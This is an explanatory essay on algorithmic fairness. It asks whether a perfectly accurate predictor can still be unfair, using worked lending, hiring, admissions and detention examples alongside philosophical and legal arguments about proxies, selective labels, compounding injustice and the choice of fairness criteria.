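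These figures describe one product and patients from more than a decade ago, so they are not evidence about the tools hospitals use in 2026. The case remains a standard example in debates about regulation. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They credit a closer measure of need with the whole rise to 46.5%, though that figure comes from the simulation, not from a retrained model. Their main point is a warning that auditors may begin only after an institution has chosen what to predict, and then never question the choice. Audits have become a central part of AI regulation. New York City requires bias audits for some hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act provides for assessments of high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed the relevant requirements.

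### Outcomes that nobody records

Every patient in the hospital study had a recorded cost, but lenders and employers often learn the outcome only for people they accepted. This problem is known as selective labels. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. The recorded outcomes may all be correct, but many are missing, and the missing ones are not a random sample.

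In the example of the 200 loan applicants, the base rates of 60% and 30% were assumed to be known, even though they include people the bank never lends to. A bank using the ordinary predictor sees outcomes only for the 94 people it approved, not for the other 106. It can tell how often its borrowers in each group repay, but it has no direct way to learn the base rates.

Missing outcomes can hide unfairness from an auditor. Suppose a loan officer approved 50 of the 60 applicants in group A who would repay, but only 10 of the 30 in group B. The officer also approved some people who defaulted. The bank then adopts a predictor that approves the 60 borrowers who repaid and refuses everyone else. It matches every outcome on record, so its true positive rate appears to be 100% in both groups. Among all applicants who would repay, the rate is 83% in group A and 33% in group B.

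A bank could try to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar files. This fails if the officer relied on something that isn't in the file, such as an impression from an interview. Lending to some refused applicants at random would give better evidence, but the bank would lose money on those who defaulted. In group B, 56 of the 62 people whom the ordinary predictor turns down would default. A court would find it even harder to justify releasing defendants at random to find out which of them commit crimes.

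An applicant who is refused a loan neither repays nor defaults, so there is no actual outcome for the predictor to match. The premise has to concern what would have happened if the bank had made the loan. This is harder to determine when the bank's decision affects the outcome, for example through the interest rate it sets.

The same data can have both selective labels and a poor stand-in for the outcome of interest. The university in Yeom and Tschantz's example records graduation instead of success, and has graduation records only for students it admitted.

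### Blaming the label and keeping the premise

Someone who accepts the premise can reply that the labels are bad in all these cases. A predictor that matches arrests is not a perfect predictor of crime. A perfect predictor of crime flags 200 people in each group, and nothing in the example suggests that it is unfair. Yeom and Tschantz call a predictor with Ŷ = Y′ "construct optimal". The gap between its predictions for two groups always equals the gap in Y′, so it can't amplify a disparity.

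This reply successfully defends the weak claim. The argument against demographic parity requires only one possible case in which groups differ in the outcome that matters, and bad labels in other cases do not rule that out. Yeom and Tschantz mention physical strength, where a model could become useless if it had to give men and women the same predictions.

But the reply makes the premise harder to apply to particular cases. In the arrest example, the groups have different arrest rates but the same crime rate, so a perfect predictor of crime satisfies demographic parity. A difference in arrest rates is therefore not enough to show that parity conflicts with predicting crime perfectly. Someone who rejects parity for a real risk tool on that ground would also need evidence that the groups differ in Y′.

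The reply also weakens Hardt and colleagues' reason for the premise, which was that the ideal predictor represents the actual outcome. The cost of a patient's care is an actual outcome too, and a perfect predictor of cost would represent it exactly. So matching an actual outcome is not enough to make a predictor fair. The outcome must also be the right one to predict, and we can't tell which one that is from a predictor's accuracy.

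The right target is not always obvious, either. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable, since one aim of the programs was to save money, and they say there is no single precise way to measure health. The algorithms they trained to predict total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions selected noticeably different groups of patients. Perfect predictors of these three outcomes would also select different groups, because sicker patients are not always more expensive.

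This is a problem for the strong claim that no predictor can be fairer than a perfect one, because that claim implies that all three predictors are as fair as possible, even though they would give extra care to different people. A hospital would still need to know which target to use, even if defenders said that each predictor is as fair as possible relative to its own target.

Friedler and colleagues' example of college admissions shows how much can depend on the choice of target. Depending on its view of what a college is for, a college might select for achievement at the time of application, select for innate potential, or try to admit applicants from different class backgrounds at similar rates. If the right target is defined as whichever one it would be fair to predict, the strong claim becomes nearly true by definition and no longer helps anyone choose a target.

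### Checking a predictor against a stand-in

Yeom and Tschantz accept that Y′ is usually unobservable, so nobody can measure how well a predictor matches it. They use construct optimality as a theoretical tool, and the weak claim can be defended in the same way, since a thought experiment doesn't require data. But an auditor needs data to assess an actual predictor. With only arrest records, the auditor in the example would pass the predictor of arrest and fail the predictor of crime, whose false positive rates appear to be 9% and 15%.

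Sometimes a second measure is available. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. But those measures are also imperfect, because people who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses. In that case, the count of chronic conditions would understate Black patients' needs too.

If there is no second measure, an auditor can still ask how much a conclusion depends on what is unknown. Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reproduce in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In the arrest example, the auditor sees 120 arrests in group A and 60 in group B, and knows that

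offenders in A / offenders in B = (120 / 60) ÷ (arrest rate of offenders in A / arrest rate of offenders in B)

Group A has twice as many offenders as group B if police are equally likely to catch offenders in both groups, and the same number if police are twice as likely to catch those in group A. Suppose the auditor has good reason to think that police are between 1.2 and 1.5 times as likely to catch offenders in group A. Then group A has between 1.33 and 1.67 times as many offenders as group B. A perfect predictor of crime would flag more people in group A, but not twice as many, so accuracy about crime could not justify a tool that flagged twice as many.

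Yeom and Tschantz propose a test along similar lines. They let α stand for the size of the real gap between groups as a fraction of the recorded gap, and require that

gap in predictions ≤ α × gap in recorded outcomes

With α = 0 this is demographic parity, and with α = 1 the predictions may differ between groups by as much as the records do. The test rules out perfect predictors of Y′ if the auditor sets α too low, and can pass a predictor that amplifies the disparity if α is too high. It also limits only the size of the gap, so a predictor could pass by flagging an acceptable number of people in each group but choosing the wrong ones.

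The values of α and the arrest ratio have to come from outside the records, for example from research on policing. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to identify who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why they think the proxy represents the underlying goal. An auditor can ask for those reasons without observing Y′, and a hospital would need them before treating accurate cost forecasts as a sign of fairness.

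## When the true outcome reflects past injustice

Even when the records are right and Y is exactly the outcome the decision-maker wants to know about, injustice may have helped produce that outcome. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, 70 people in group B would default. Suppose 30 of them would repay if employers had not underpaid them because of their group. Without the underpayment, 60 applicants in each group would repay. The bank's perfect predictor correctly predicts that these 30 applicants will default, so the bank refuses all of them.

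When the pandemic stopped students in England from sitting their A-level exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, assigned grades with an algorithm that relied on how each school's earlier students had done. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) reports that the algorithm capped the marks of strong students at weaker schools, which disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, the marks went up to match teachers' predictions. A perfect predictor of exam results would not have held back those strong students, but it would still have given low grades to students whose schools had taught them badly. In the paper's terms, perfect prediction removes "technical bias", the errors that a system adds, but not "social bias", the inequalities already present in society.

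### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming criteria

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness criterion bias preserving if a perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, would always satisfy it, and bias transforming if a perfect classifier can fail it. By this test, equalized odds is bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming.

They apply this test to 20 criteria from a 2018 review by Verma and Rubin and report that 13 are bias preserving. Eleven of the 13 pass without conditions. The other two concern direct use of the protected characteristic, and a perfect classifier is sure to satisfy them only if perfect prediction is possible without using it, so the count is 11 if "always" is taken strictly.

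Hardt and colleagues used the same mathematical test, which checks whether a perfect predictor satisfies a criterion, but they counted failure against the criterion. They objected to demographic parity because it rules out the ideal predictor. Wachter and colleagues treat passing as a warning sign, because a criterion that a perfect copy of the past satisfies cannot detect any injustice in that past. They don't dispute Hardt and colleagues' mathematics, so the two groups disagree only about whether copying the outcome is acceptable.

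Labeling a criterion "bias preserving" does not establish that it preserves an injustice, because the test does not depend on why groups differ. Equalized odds counts as bias preserving even for a model that predicts biopsy results, where there may be no injustice to preserve. Wachter and colleagues define social bias neutrally, as any systematic preference to make positive decisions for one group relative to another. They accept bias-preserving criteria where the true labels can be known exactly, where no bias exists, or where the disparity already has a legal justification.

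"Preserving" is also too strong, because equalized odds allows a bank to reproduce the gap between 60% and 30% but doesn't require it. A bank that approved all 200 applicants would satisfy equalized odds and eliminate the gap, and so would a bank that refused them all. When a bank does reproduce the gap, it is usually because it is pursuing accuracy, which a bias-preserving criterion doesn't restrict.

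Wachter and colleagues prefer conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. Equalized odds has the same form, with the outcome itself as the chosen respect. They object that people who use equalized odds accept the outcome as a good reason for treating groups differently without having to defend that choice.

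Making the choice openly is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a better choice. If the bank compared only applicants with equal salaries, it could refuse the 30 underpaid applicants because their salaries are low and still satisfy the criterion. Wachter and colleagues concede that developers might pick convenient conditions, and want companies to publish their choices and summary statistics so that others can object.

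Researchers still use the classification, but they differ in which kind of method they prefer. *Privilege Scores* (2025) describes a growing body of work on bias-transforming methods, and proposes scores to identify which individuals these methods should help and to explain how a group's privileges arise. It says bias-preserving methods assume a neutral status quo, with no discrimination in the real world. But people can use these methods without believing that. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search engines, deliberately takes a bias-preserving approach while acknowledging that gender bias already exists. It aims to represent people correctly and to keep search engines from adding more bias.

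### The argument from EU law

European Union law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a minimum height for a job disadvantages women. If a claimant presents enough evidence of indirect discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer or bank, which must show either that no discrimination occurred or that the rule serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. Physical requirements for firefighters can be justified on these grounds.

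Wachter and colleagues argue that the purpose of this law is substantive equality. Formal equality requires only that like cases be treated alike, while substantive equality also requires action against historical disadvantages so that people can compete from the same starting point. They cite decisions of the European Court of Justice and several legal scholars, though they note that scholars disagree about what the goal involves and what duties it creates.

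Wachter and colleagues conclude that an accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving criterion will often reproduce the disparities in its data. A claimant could therefore point to a known history of disparity in, say, hiring, without needing much evidence about the model itself. The company would then have to justify the model. That could be difficult, because a practice counts as necessary only if there is no less harmful way to achieve the same aim, and Wachter and colleagues think bias-transforming criteria may provide a less harmful way.

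They do not say that bias-preserving criteria are illegal. They note that their legal argument also applies to ordinary models trained without any fairness constraint, so it is about accurate prediction in unequal societies rather than the criteria themselves.

The step about necessity is the most doubtful. British guidance quoted by Wachter and colleagues refers to alternatives that "would meet the aim without too much difficulty". In the running example, demographic parity causes at least 30 wrong decisions among 200 applicants. A bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay could reasonably say this alternative does not meet its aim. Wachter and colleagues describe that aim as a legitimate interest that can also protect applicants from loans they cannot repay. They warn that blindly enforcing parity in lending could bankrupt more people in disadvantaged groups.

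The law as they describe it is compatible with the weak claim that a perfect predictor is not unfair merely because its rate of positive predictions differs between groups. Some of the courts' tests for indirect discrimination resemble demographic parity, but a court that finds a disparity then asks whether it is justified. However, the law requires the bank to explain the disparity, whereas Hardt and colleagues thought that matching the actual outcome was a sufficient explanation.

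*Impossibility of What?* (Green, 2021) makes a related criticism without relying on European law. It argues that the dominant, "formal" approach to algorithmic fairness is badly suited to pursuing equality because its analysis is too narrow. The criteria in the COMPAS dispute, for example, compare predictions with outcomes and leave out how the outcomes came about.

### Unequal lives and equal potential

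Hertweck and colleagues argue that even if injustice explains why groups differ, it does not follow that predictions should not differ between them.

They start from Friedler and colleagues' distinction between people's real qualities and the measurements of them, and add a "potential space" for people's innate potential. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished native endowments from the abilities people develop. "Life's bias" is whatever makes groups with the same potential end up with different abilities, such as one group having better schools or better-connected parents.

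An example from Reuben Binns shows the difference between life's bias and bad measurement. Suppose women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. Lenders may let men pay late without recording it as a failure, which would make the record misleading. Or women may find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents, in which case the record is accurate and the difference comes from life's bias.

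One reason to treat the two cases alike is that people aren't responsible for either. An applicant does not choose to have her reliability mismeasured, and does not choose the circumstances she was born into. Hertweck and colleagues use this reasoning to construct a rule. Setting mismeasurement aside, the rule is that demographic parity should be enforced if and only if

1. the groups have equal innate potential, and
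2. unjust life's bias has made their abilities unequal.

The word "unjust" matters because some of life's bias may be acceptable. Parents in one culture may read to their children more than parents in another, and the children's abilities may differ as a result. Some philosophers don't consider this difference unjust, but luck egalitarians do, because they consider inequalities unjust when the people affected are not responsible for them. Whether the rule requires parity can therefore depend on which theory of justice is correct.

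### A case where parity harms the victims of injustice

Hertweck and colleagues then argue that the rule is wrong even when everyone agrees about the injustice. In their example, a severe congenital disorder causes great pain and an early death. Everyone has the same natural risk of the disorder, but the risk rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Job discrimination has kept many mothers in the green group poor, so they live near chemical factories more often than mothers in the orange group do. Doctors can prevent the disorder by treating the mother before the birth, but the child will then have migraines about once a month. A perfect predictor identifies which pregnancies need the treatment.

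Both conditions of the rule are met, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the disorder would affect 20 in every 1,000 pregnancies in the green group and 5 in every 1,000 in the orange group. If doctors treated 5 per 1,000 in each group, 15 children in the green group would be born with a disorder that doctors could have prevented, adding to the harm the group has already suffered. If they treated 20 per 1,000, 15 children in the orange group would have migraines from treatment they didn't need. Any rate in between would still cause 15 errors across the two groups.

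Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the perfect predictor is fair here because nobody has any claim to a different decision. Everyone who would have the disorder is better off with the treatment, and everyone else is better off without it. Their argument doesn't rely on the total harm avoided, since many people think it can be wrong to sacrifice some individuals to reduce total harm.

The example is unusual because accuracy is in each person's interest. Hertweck and colleagues reply that this is more common than it seems, since a student may be harmed by admission to a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record. This is plausible for some students and prisoners, but a student with a low predicted exam grade would usually be better off with a higher prediction, even if the low one is right, and some of the bank's refused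 applicants would rather get the loan and default. So the example disproves the general rule without showing that the bank's perfect predictor is fair. It does support the weak claim in a surprisingly difficult case, because the gap between the groups' predictions is plainly not unfair even though discrimination caused it.

### A case for parity without injustice

Another example from Hertweck and colleagues is meant to show that parity can be right even when nobody has suffered an injustice. After a flood, an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones. Most of the orange group live in the city and most of the green group live in the suburbs, only because people have a mild and innocent preference for living near members of their own group. A drone sent to the city is much more likely to save someone because the city is crowded. An algorithm that maximizes the number of lives saved would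 give people in the orange group perhaps ten times the green group's chance of rescue.

Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown because they live in a suburb. Hertweck and colleagues infer that fairness calls for equal chances for the two groups, though they would accept a compromise to save more people. They admit that this example is less robust than the one about the disorder.

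The drone example is also not a counterexample to perfect prediction. Hertweck and colleagues assume that the rescuers have no perfect predictor. A perfect predictor of who needs rescuing would give the same answer for every stranded person, and so would satisfy demographic parity. The inequality arises because there are too few drones and someone has decided to send them where each flight is most likely to succeed.

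Together, the two examples show that an unjust cause is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity to be the right criterion. Hertweck and colleagues suggest also considering who benefits from the predictions and who is harmed by them.

### Compounding injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has developed an objection that considers both the cause of a disadvantage and its effects. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2023) distinguishes two ways past injustice can affect predictions. Sometimes it makes the data inaccurate, and then better data will help. In other cases it creates real differences in people's skills, health or wealth. Lenders and employers who measure these differences accurately can compound the injustice, and better data won't prevent this.

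A report of one of Hellman's talks, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, gives the example of a woman whose income is low because women are paid less. If a lender refuses her a loan because of her income, it compounds the injustice. Applied to one of the 30 underpaid applicants, the argument runs:

1. Employers wronged the applicant by underpaying her.
2. She would default because of the underpayment.
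3. The bank refuses her because she would default.
4. The refusal is a further disadvantage to her.
5. So the bank carries the original wrong into another part of her life, which it has a moral reason not to do.

The bank may have had no part in the underpayment. Hellman (2020), in a draft of *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, lists several ways past injustice might affect people's obligations today. They may have to help build more just institutions or compensate the victims. There may also be limits on how they may treat victims, and these can apply to a bank that has done nothing wrong before.

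Hellman concludes that we have a reason to avoid compounding injustice, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, must be weighed against other reasons when deciding how to act. The argument therefore doesn't forbid every decision that risks compounding injustice, which would include almost any decision based on facts about people. For example, a hospital shouldn't hire an untrained surgeon, even if unjust schooling explains the lack of training. On Hellman's view, the hospital has a reason to regret rejecting the applicant and perhaps to offer training, but patients' safety matters more.

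Step 4 can also fail, because an applicant who would lose her home after defaulting may be better off without the loan. For the same reason, the objection doesn't apply to the predictor of the congenital disorder. Its predictions reflect past injustice just as closely as the bank's do, but doctors use them to help the victims.

Demographic parity is a poor remedy for compounding because it concerns groups, and only particular people have the complaint. Suppose the bank adopts parity but cannot tell which 30 of the 70 defaulters in group B were underpaid, so it picks any extra borrowers at random from the 70.

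| Policy | Defaulters approved in B | Underpaid applicants approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Parity at 30% | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Parity at 45% | 15 | 6 of 30 |
| Parity at 60% | 30 | 13 of 30 |

Even at 60%, more than half of the extra loans go to people who would have defaulted anyway. At 30%, the bank satisfies parity without helping any of the underpaid applicants. Someone who accepts Hellman's argument might therefore prefer a cheaper loan or a longer repayment period for anyone who can show they were underpaid, whatever their group.

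### Eidelson's alternative

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate prediction can be troubling but doubts that this is because it compounds past injustice. If whatever counts as merit is unevenly distributed, accurate sorting reproduces that pattern, and a more random procedure would not. Eidelson mainly worries that this sustains social patterns that undermine equality of status and opportunity. This objection concerns future effects on society and does not depend on the bank wronging the individuals it refuses.

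The two objections apply to different cases. If a man in group A cannot get a loan because his employer cheated him out of his wages, he can object that the refusal compounds an injustice, even if nothing similar happens to the rest of his group. If a whole group had a high default rate for innocent reasons, refusing loans to most of its members would not compound an injustice, but it could still keep the group poor and lower its standing.

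Eidelson's comparison with random procedures also shows how weakening the pattern might reduce accuracy. If the bank chose 90 borrowers by lottery, it would lend to 45 people in each group on average, and only about 40 of the 90 would repay, whereas all 90 would repay under perfect prediction. Few people would recommend the lottery, but a society with entrenched inequality might accept some loss of accuracy to reduce it.

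These arguments affect the strong claim, that no predictor can be fairer than a perfect one, in different ways. Hellman calls the harm done by accurate data an "unfairness", so on this view a decision can be unfair even if the prediction behind it is correct. Someone who objects only to the social pattern can accept that the perfect predictor is as fair as possible and still say that using it is sometimes a bad idea. Neither objection refutes the weak claim, because neither implies that a gap is unfair in itself. Hellman's objection depends on how the gap arose, and Eidelson's on what it leads to.

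### Hedden on where the unfairness lies

Hedden accepts that predictors can have unjust results, but denies that this makes the predictors unfair. The unfairness may lie in the background conditions of society or in the decisions people make with the predictions. The predictions may also have side effects, such as strengthening stereotypes when people see one group's high risk scores.

Suppose a city charges people to drive at rush hour to reduce traffic. The charge takes a larger share of poor people's incomes, and they may also have longer drives to work. The city could abandon the charge or exempt poor drivers, but Hedden thinks it would be better to keep the charge and cut income tax for people with low earnings. The charge doesn't have to solve both congestion and inequality. In the same way, a society can use an accurate predictor and deal with injustice through criminal justice reform,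 taxes or reparations.

This fits the example of the underpaid applicants well. If employers paid them fairly, all 30 would repay. The same perfect predictor would then approve 60 people in each group, achieving demographic parity without anyone enforcing it. Forcing equal approvals while wages stay unequal would leave the cause in place.

Hedden also suggests that decision-makers could use different risk thresholds for different groups, such as approving applicants from group B at a lower score. This works less well with a perfect predictor, because every score is either 0 or 1 and changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 has no effect. To approve more people from group B, the bank would have to lend to applicants it knows will default. It could do that, but it would be giving aid rather than correcting a judgment about risk.

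The analogy also assumes that someone can carry out the better plan. A government may control both road charges and taxes, but a bank doesn't set other employers' wages. Hedden acknowledges that the most effective remedies may be politically impossible, and that the companies that design algorithms often lack the power to carry them out. In some such cases, there is good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it. Hedden describes this as a second-best solution that fairness doesn't require, and adds that public bodies may have stricter obligations than private ones.

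In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) reaches a similar practical conclusion about criminal risk assessment through a different argument. Mayson argues that removing inputs correlated with race, equalizing predictions across races and giving up algorithms are superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. Because all prediction uses the past to guess the future, Mayson traces the inequality to prediction itself, whether a person or a program does it. On this account, a judge who correctly predicted every arrest would raise the same problem as a perfect algorithm.

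### Whether passing injustice on is itself unfair

Some of Hedden's critics think that fairness can't be assessed apart from a society's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view, but not all of them count against a perfect predictor. Lazar and Stone object to models that are less accurate for disadvantaged groups when that accuracy could reasonably be improved. Grant points out that poor people who would repay have trouble proving it, because they share so many features with people who would not. Neither objection applies to a perfect predictor, which is equally accurate for everyone and correctly classifies every poor applicant who would repay. The objection that predictions compound past injustice still applies, because it doesn't depend on errors.

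Hedden's thought experiment does not quite answer that complaint. He allows that people may have acquired their characteristics unfairly, but he assigns them to two rooms at random and concludes that no one is treated unfairly because of their room. Random assignment guarantees that the rooms had nothing to do with the earlier injustice, whereas employers underpaid the 30 applicants because they belonged to group B. Hedden recognizes that race and gender differ from rooms in this way, and he uses the example only to argue that certain statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness.

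A more radical criticism questions whether a group can be separated from its disadvantages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some traits are part of what makes up a social category. If society steers men towards mathematics, having a mathematics degree may be part of what it is to be a man, and an algorithm that uses the degree is not blind to sex. If low pay is likewise part of what it is to belong to group B, a bank that refuses people because of low pay is responding to their group membership. This argument depends on a disputed theory of social groups, and Weinberger, among others, rejects the theory's consequences for how we identify discrimination.

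The disagreement can also be seen as one about whom an underpaid applicant should be compared with. A defender of the perfect predictor can tell her that everyone in group A who was going to default was refused too. She can answer that she should be compared with people in group A who have the same abilities and work equally hard, but whose employers paid them properly, and that those people got loans. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar general point, that treating similar people similarly can reproduce unfairness if the measure of similarity reflects past privilege. Future repayment is an accurate measure, but it reflects past privilege here.

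The defender's comparison is the right one for judging whether the bank has misjudged her as a borrower, and hers is the right one for judging whether she has had a fair chance of getting a loan. The bank can assess her correctly even if she has been denied that chance, and Hedden would say that her complaint should then go to her employer. On Hellman's argument, the bank is also partly responsible, because it knowingly uses the results of the underpayment against her.

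That responsibility comes from how the bank uses the forecast. Doctors who used an equally accurate forecast to treat children in polluted neighborhoods would not be compounding an injustice. So one can accept that the predictor is fair and that refusing the loan is unfair, provided that the bank can choose how to use the prediction. If the prediction automatically decides the loan, the person who installs the predictor has already made that choice, and calling the predictor fair does not answer the applicant's complaint.

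## Whether a correct prediction justifies the decision based on it

An employer can correctly predict how profitable each applicant would be and still hire unfairly. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) describes a company where new employees do better if a parent already works there, because the parent can introduce them to colleagues and help them learn how the company works. The company therefore prefers such applicants. Few non-Christian applicants have a parent there, perhaps because many are children of recent immigrants, so the company rejects them more often than equally talented and diligent Christians. Although the company's beliefs about profitability are true, its hiring is unjust if, as Rawls held, people with the same talent and diligence should have the same chance of a job.

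This objection differs from compounding injustice because it applies even if nobody wronged the applicants or their parents. The objection is that a correct forecast doesn't establish who should get the job. To defend its hiring as fair, the company would also have to show that jobs should go to the most profitable people. Similarly, a bank that correctly forecasts a default still has to show that loans should depend on whether the borrower will repay. Most people accept this for ordinary loans, which may be why the premise seems obvious in the lending example. It is less obvious that university places should depend on predicted grades, or a defendant's freedom on predicted crimes.

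### Predictive and allocative fairness

Like Hedden, Beigang assesses predictions and decisions separately. A predictive model gives each person a probability, and a decision function turns that probability into a decision, for example by granting a loan to anyone whose predicted chance of default is below 30%.

The prediction and the decision can each be unfair. Predictive fairness requires that the model's errors not be biased against a group, and equalized odds is one possible test of this. Allocative fairness concerns who receives the good. For each good, Beigang asks which characteristics must be correlated with receiving it and which must not be. This test for allocative fairness assumes that all predictions are perfectly accurate, so any remaining unfairness must come from the decision function.

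Beigang illustrates this with eight university applicants, four of whom have dyslexia. The university admits anyone whose predicted chance of getting good grades is above 0.7. Two of the applicants without dyslexia and one of those with it pass this threshold, and these three are the only ones who would get good grades. But if a learning difficulty should not affect anyone's chance of a university place, the admission rates of 50% and 25% are unfair, and better predictions would not make them fair.

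Beigang suggests that a different threshold for applicants with dyslexia might help, but it wouldn't with the numbers in the example. The three applicants with dyslexia who would not succeed all have the same score, 0.4, so a lower threshold admits either one person from the group or all four. To admit two, the university would need some other way to choose, such as school grades. It would also be admitting someone it expects to do badly, unless more support could change that.

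Beigang uses the distinction between predictions and decisions to answer the objection that a perfect predictor violates demographic parity. Beigang argues that parity makes no sense as a test of predictions, because it ignores whether they are true. It can only be a rule for moving from predictions to decisions, so a perfect predictor's violation of it is no reason to reject it. This is a fair criticism of Hardt and colleagues, who define parity as a condition on decisions, such as granting a loan, and then reject it because it rules out a perfect predictor.

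However, defenders of the argument can easily repair it by saying that lending to exactly the people who will repay is not unfair merely because the groups' approval rates differ. This is a claim about how to distribute loans, so it needs support from a view about what loans are for. Beigang expects the right rule to vary from one good to another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found, using the COMPAS data, that parity in pretrial release would lead to more violent crime and more needless detention. Beigang replies that this shows at most that parity is the wrong rule for that kind of decision. On this view, the weak claim holds for all predictors, but the corresponding claim about decisions holds only for some goods.

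### Equal chances for people with equal claims

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a principle for working out which criterion suits which decision. It uses three variables:

- J, the justifier, is whatever justifies giving one person more than another, such as need, effort or merit.
- U is the benefit or harm that the person receives.
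- G is membership in a socially salient group, such as a race or a religion.

A decision procedure is fair only if people with equal claims have equal prospects of benefit, whatever their group:

E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b), for every j

As before, E is the average. Loi and colleagues don't specify J. It has to come from a separate theory of justice, and the criterion depends on which theory is used.

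Suppose first that the outcome justifies the inequality and the decision is the benefit, so that J = Y and U = D, where D = 1 is a favorable decision. Since D is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it equals 1, and the principle becomes

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

If the decision simply follows the prediction, this is equalized odds. Now suppose instead that the decision justifies the inequality and the outcome is the benefit, so that J = D and U = Y:

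P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = b), for d = 0 and d = 1

For d = 1 this is predictive parity, and for d = 0 it adds the same requirement for people who get an unfavorable decision. Demographic parity also follows from the principle when everyone has an equal claim to the good, because J is then the same for all of them and drops out of the formula, leaving P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).

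The case for equalized odds is easiest to see with grades. Loi and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Long, in which a fallible grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. Each grade is correct two times out of three for both groups, so predictive parity holds. But the grader gives an A to 200 of the 201 Muslim students who deserve one and to only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who do. The grader is plainly unfair, and equalized odds is the relevant criterion because a paper's quality is what justifies its grade.

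A case for predictive parity is harder to find. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and recommends racing only to those who seem unlikely to have a fatal crash. They assume that people who received the recommendation have a claim to survive the race, and that people who ignored a warning have no comparable claim. The recommendation is then the justifier and survival is the benefit, so drivers the company encouraged to race should be equally likely to survive whatever their group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to fit the criterion.

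A perfect predictor satisfies the principle if J = Y and U = D, because everyone with the same outcome gets the same decision. With a different justifier, it may violate the principle. Suppose 50 Christians and 50 non-Christians, all equally talented and diligent, apply to Beigang's company. Only 20 of the Christians and 5 of the non-Christians will be profitable enough, because only they have a parent on the staff. The company predicts this perfectly and hires those 25 people.

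| Applicants compared | Christians hired | Non-Christians hired |
|---|---|---|
| Those who will be profitable enough | 100% | 100% |
| Those who will not | 0% | 0% |
| Those who are talented and diligent | 40% | 10% |

The hiring passes the test if profitability justifies getting a job, but fails if talent and diligence do, even though the company predicted correctly for every applicant.

A procedure can pass the test without being just. A lottery would pass no matter what the justifier is, but it would often give the good to people with no special claim to it. Loi and colleagues therefore present the principle as a necessary condition of fairness and leave open whether there are other conditions.

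### Grading a paper and detaining a defendant

A perfect grader is the best case for the strong claim that no predictor can be fairer than a perfect one. A paper's quality is already fixed when the grader reads it, and that quality determines the grade it deserves. If every grade is correct, every student gets the grade their paper deserves.

Suppose a court detains exactly those defendants who would commit another crime if released. Like the grader's, its error rates are zero in every group. But the people it detains have not committed the predicted crime, and the detention prevents them from committing it. If people deserve to lose their freedom only for what they have done, the predicted crime does not justify detention in the way that a good paper justifies an A.

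In another of Beigang's examples, a system recommends closer monitoring of people who are likely to reoffend. Beigang assumes, for the sake of the example, that people deserve monitoring because of an inclination towards crime, so the decision function would be fair if the predictions were perfect. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which some readers will accept for monitoring but few would accept for a year in jail.

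The court could appeal to other people's safety instead. A quarantine also confines people who have done nothing to deserve it, and most of us think it can be justified. An accurate forecast is important to this argument, since there is no reason to confine someone who poses no danger. But accuracy alone does not justify detention. If weekly supervision would prevent the crime just as well, detention is unnecessary, even though the defendant would have offended if released unsupervised.

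*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) helps explain why the timing matters. In its model, people know how an algorithm works and choose their behavior accordingly. The algorithm then makes a decision based on an imperfect signal of what they did. If its error rates are equal across groups, the same behavior brings the same chance of each decision in every group, so everyone has the same incentives. A perfect algorithm in this model punishes all and only those who offend, so anyone can avoid punishment by not offending, but a defendant whom the court detains before the predicted offense does not have that option.

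### Applying a rule impartially

Castro gives a general explanation of what goes wrong when people treat such criteria as tests of fairness. He distinguishes the rule a system uses from the "ultimate rule" it is meant to follow. Someone who has trouble telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers might classify the dogs by height and weight to try to satisfy the ultimate rule, which is to label French bulldogs as French bulldogs. Castro argues that equal error rates and calibration show only whether a system applies its ultimate rule equally and impartially, which he calls formal fairness. They don't show whether the ultimate rule neglects the needs of the worst off or sustains an oppressive practice.

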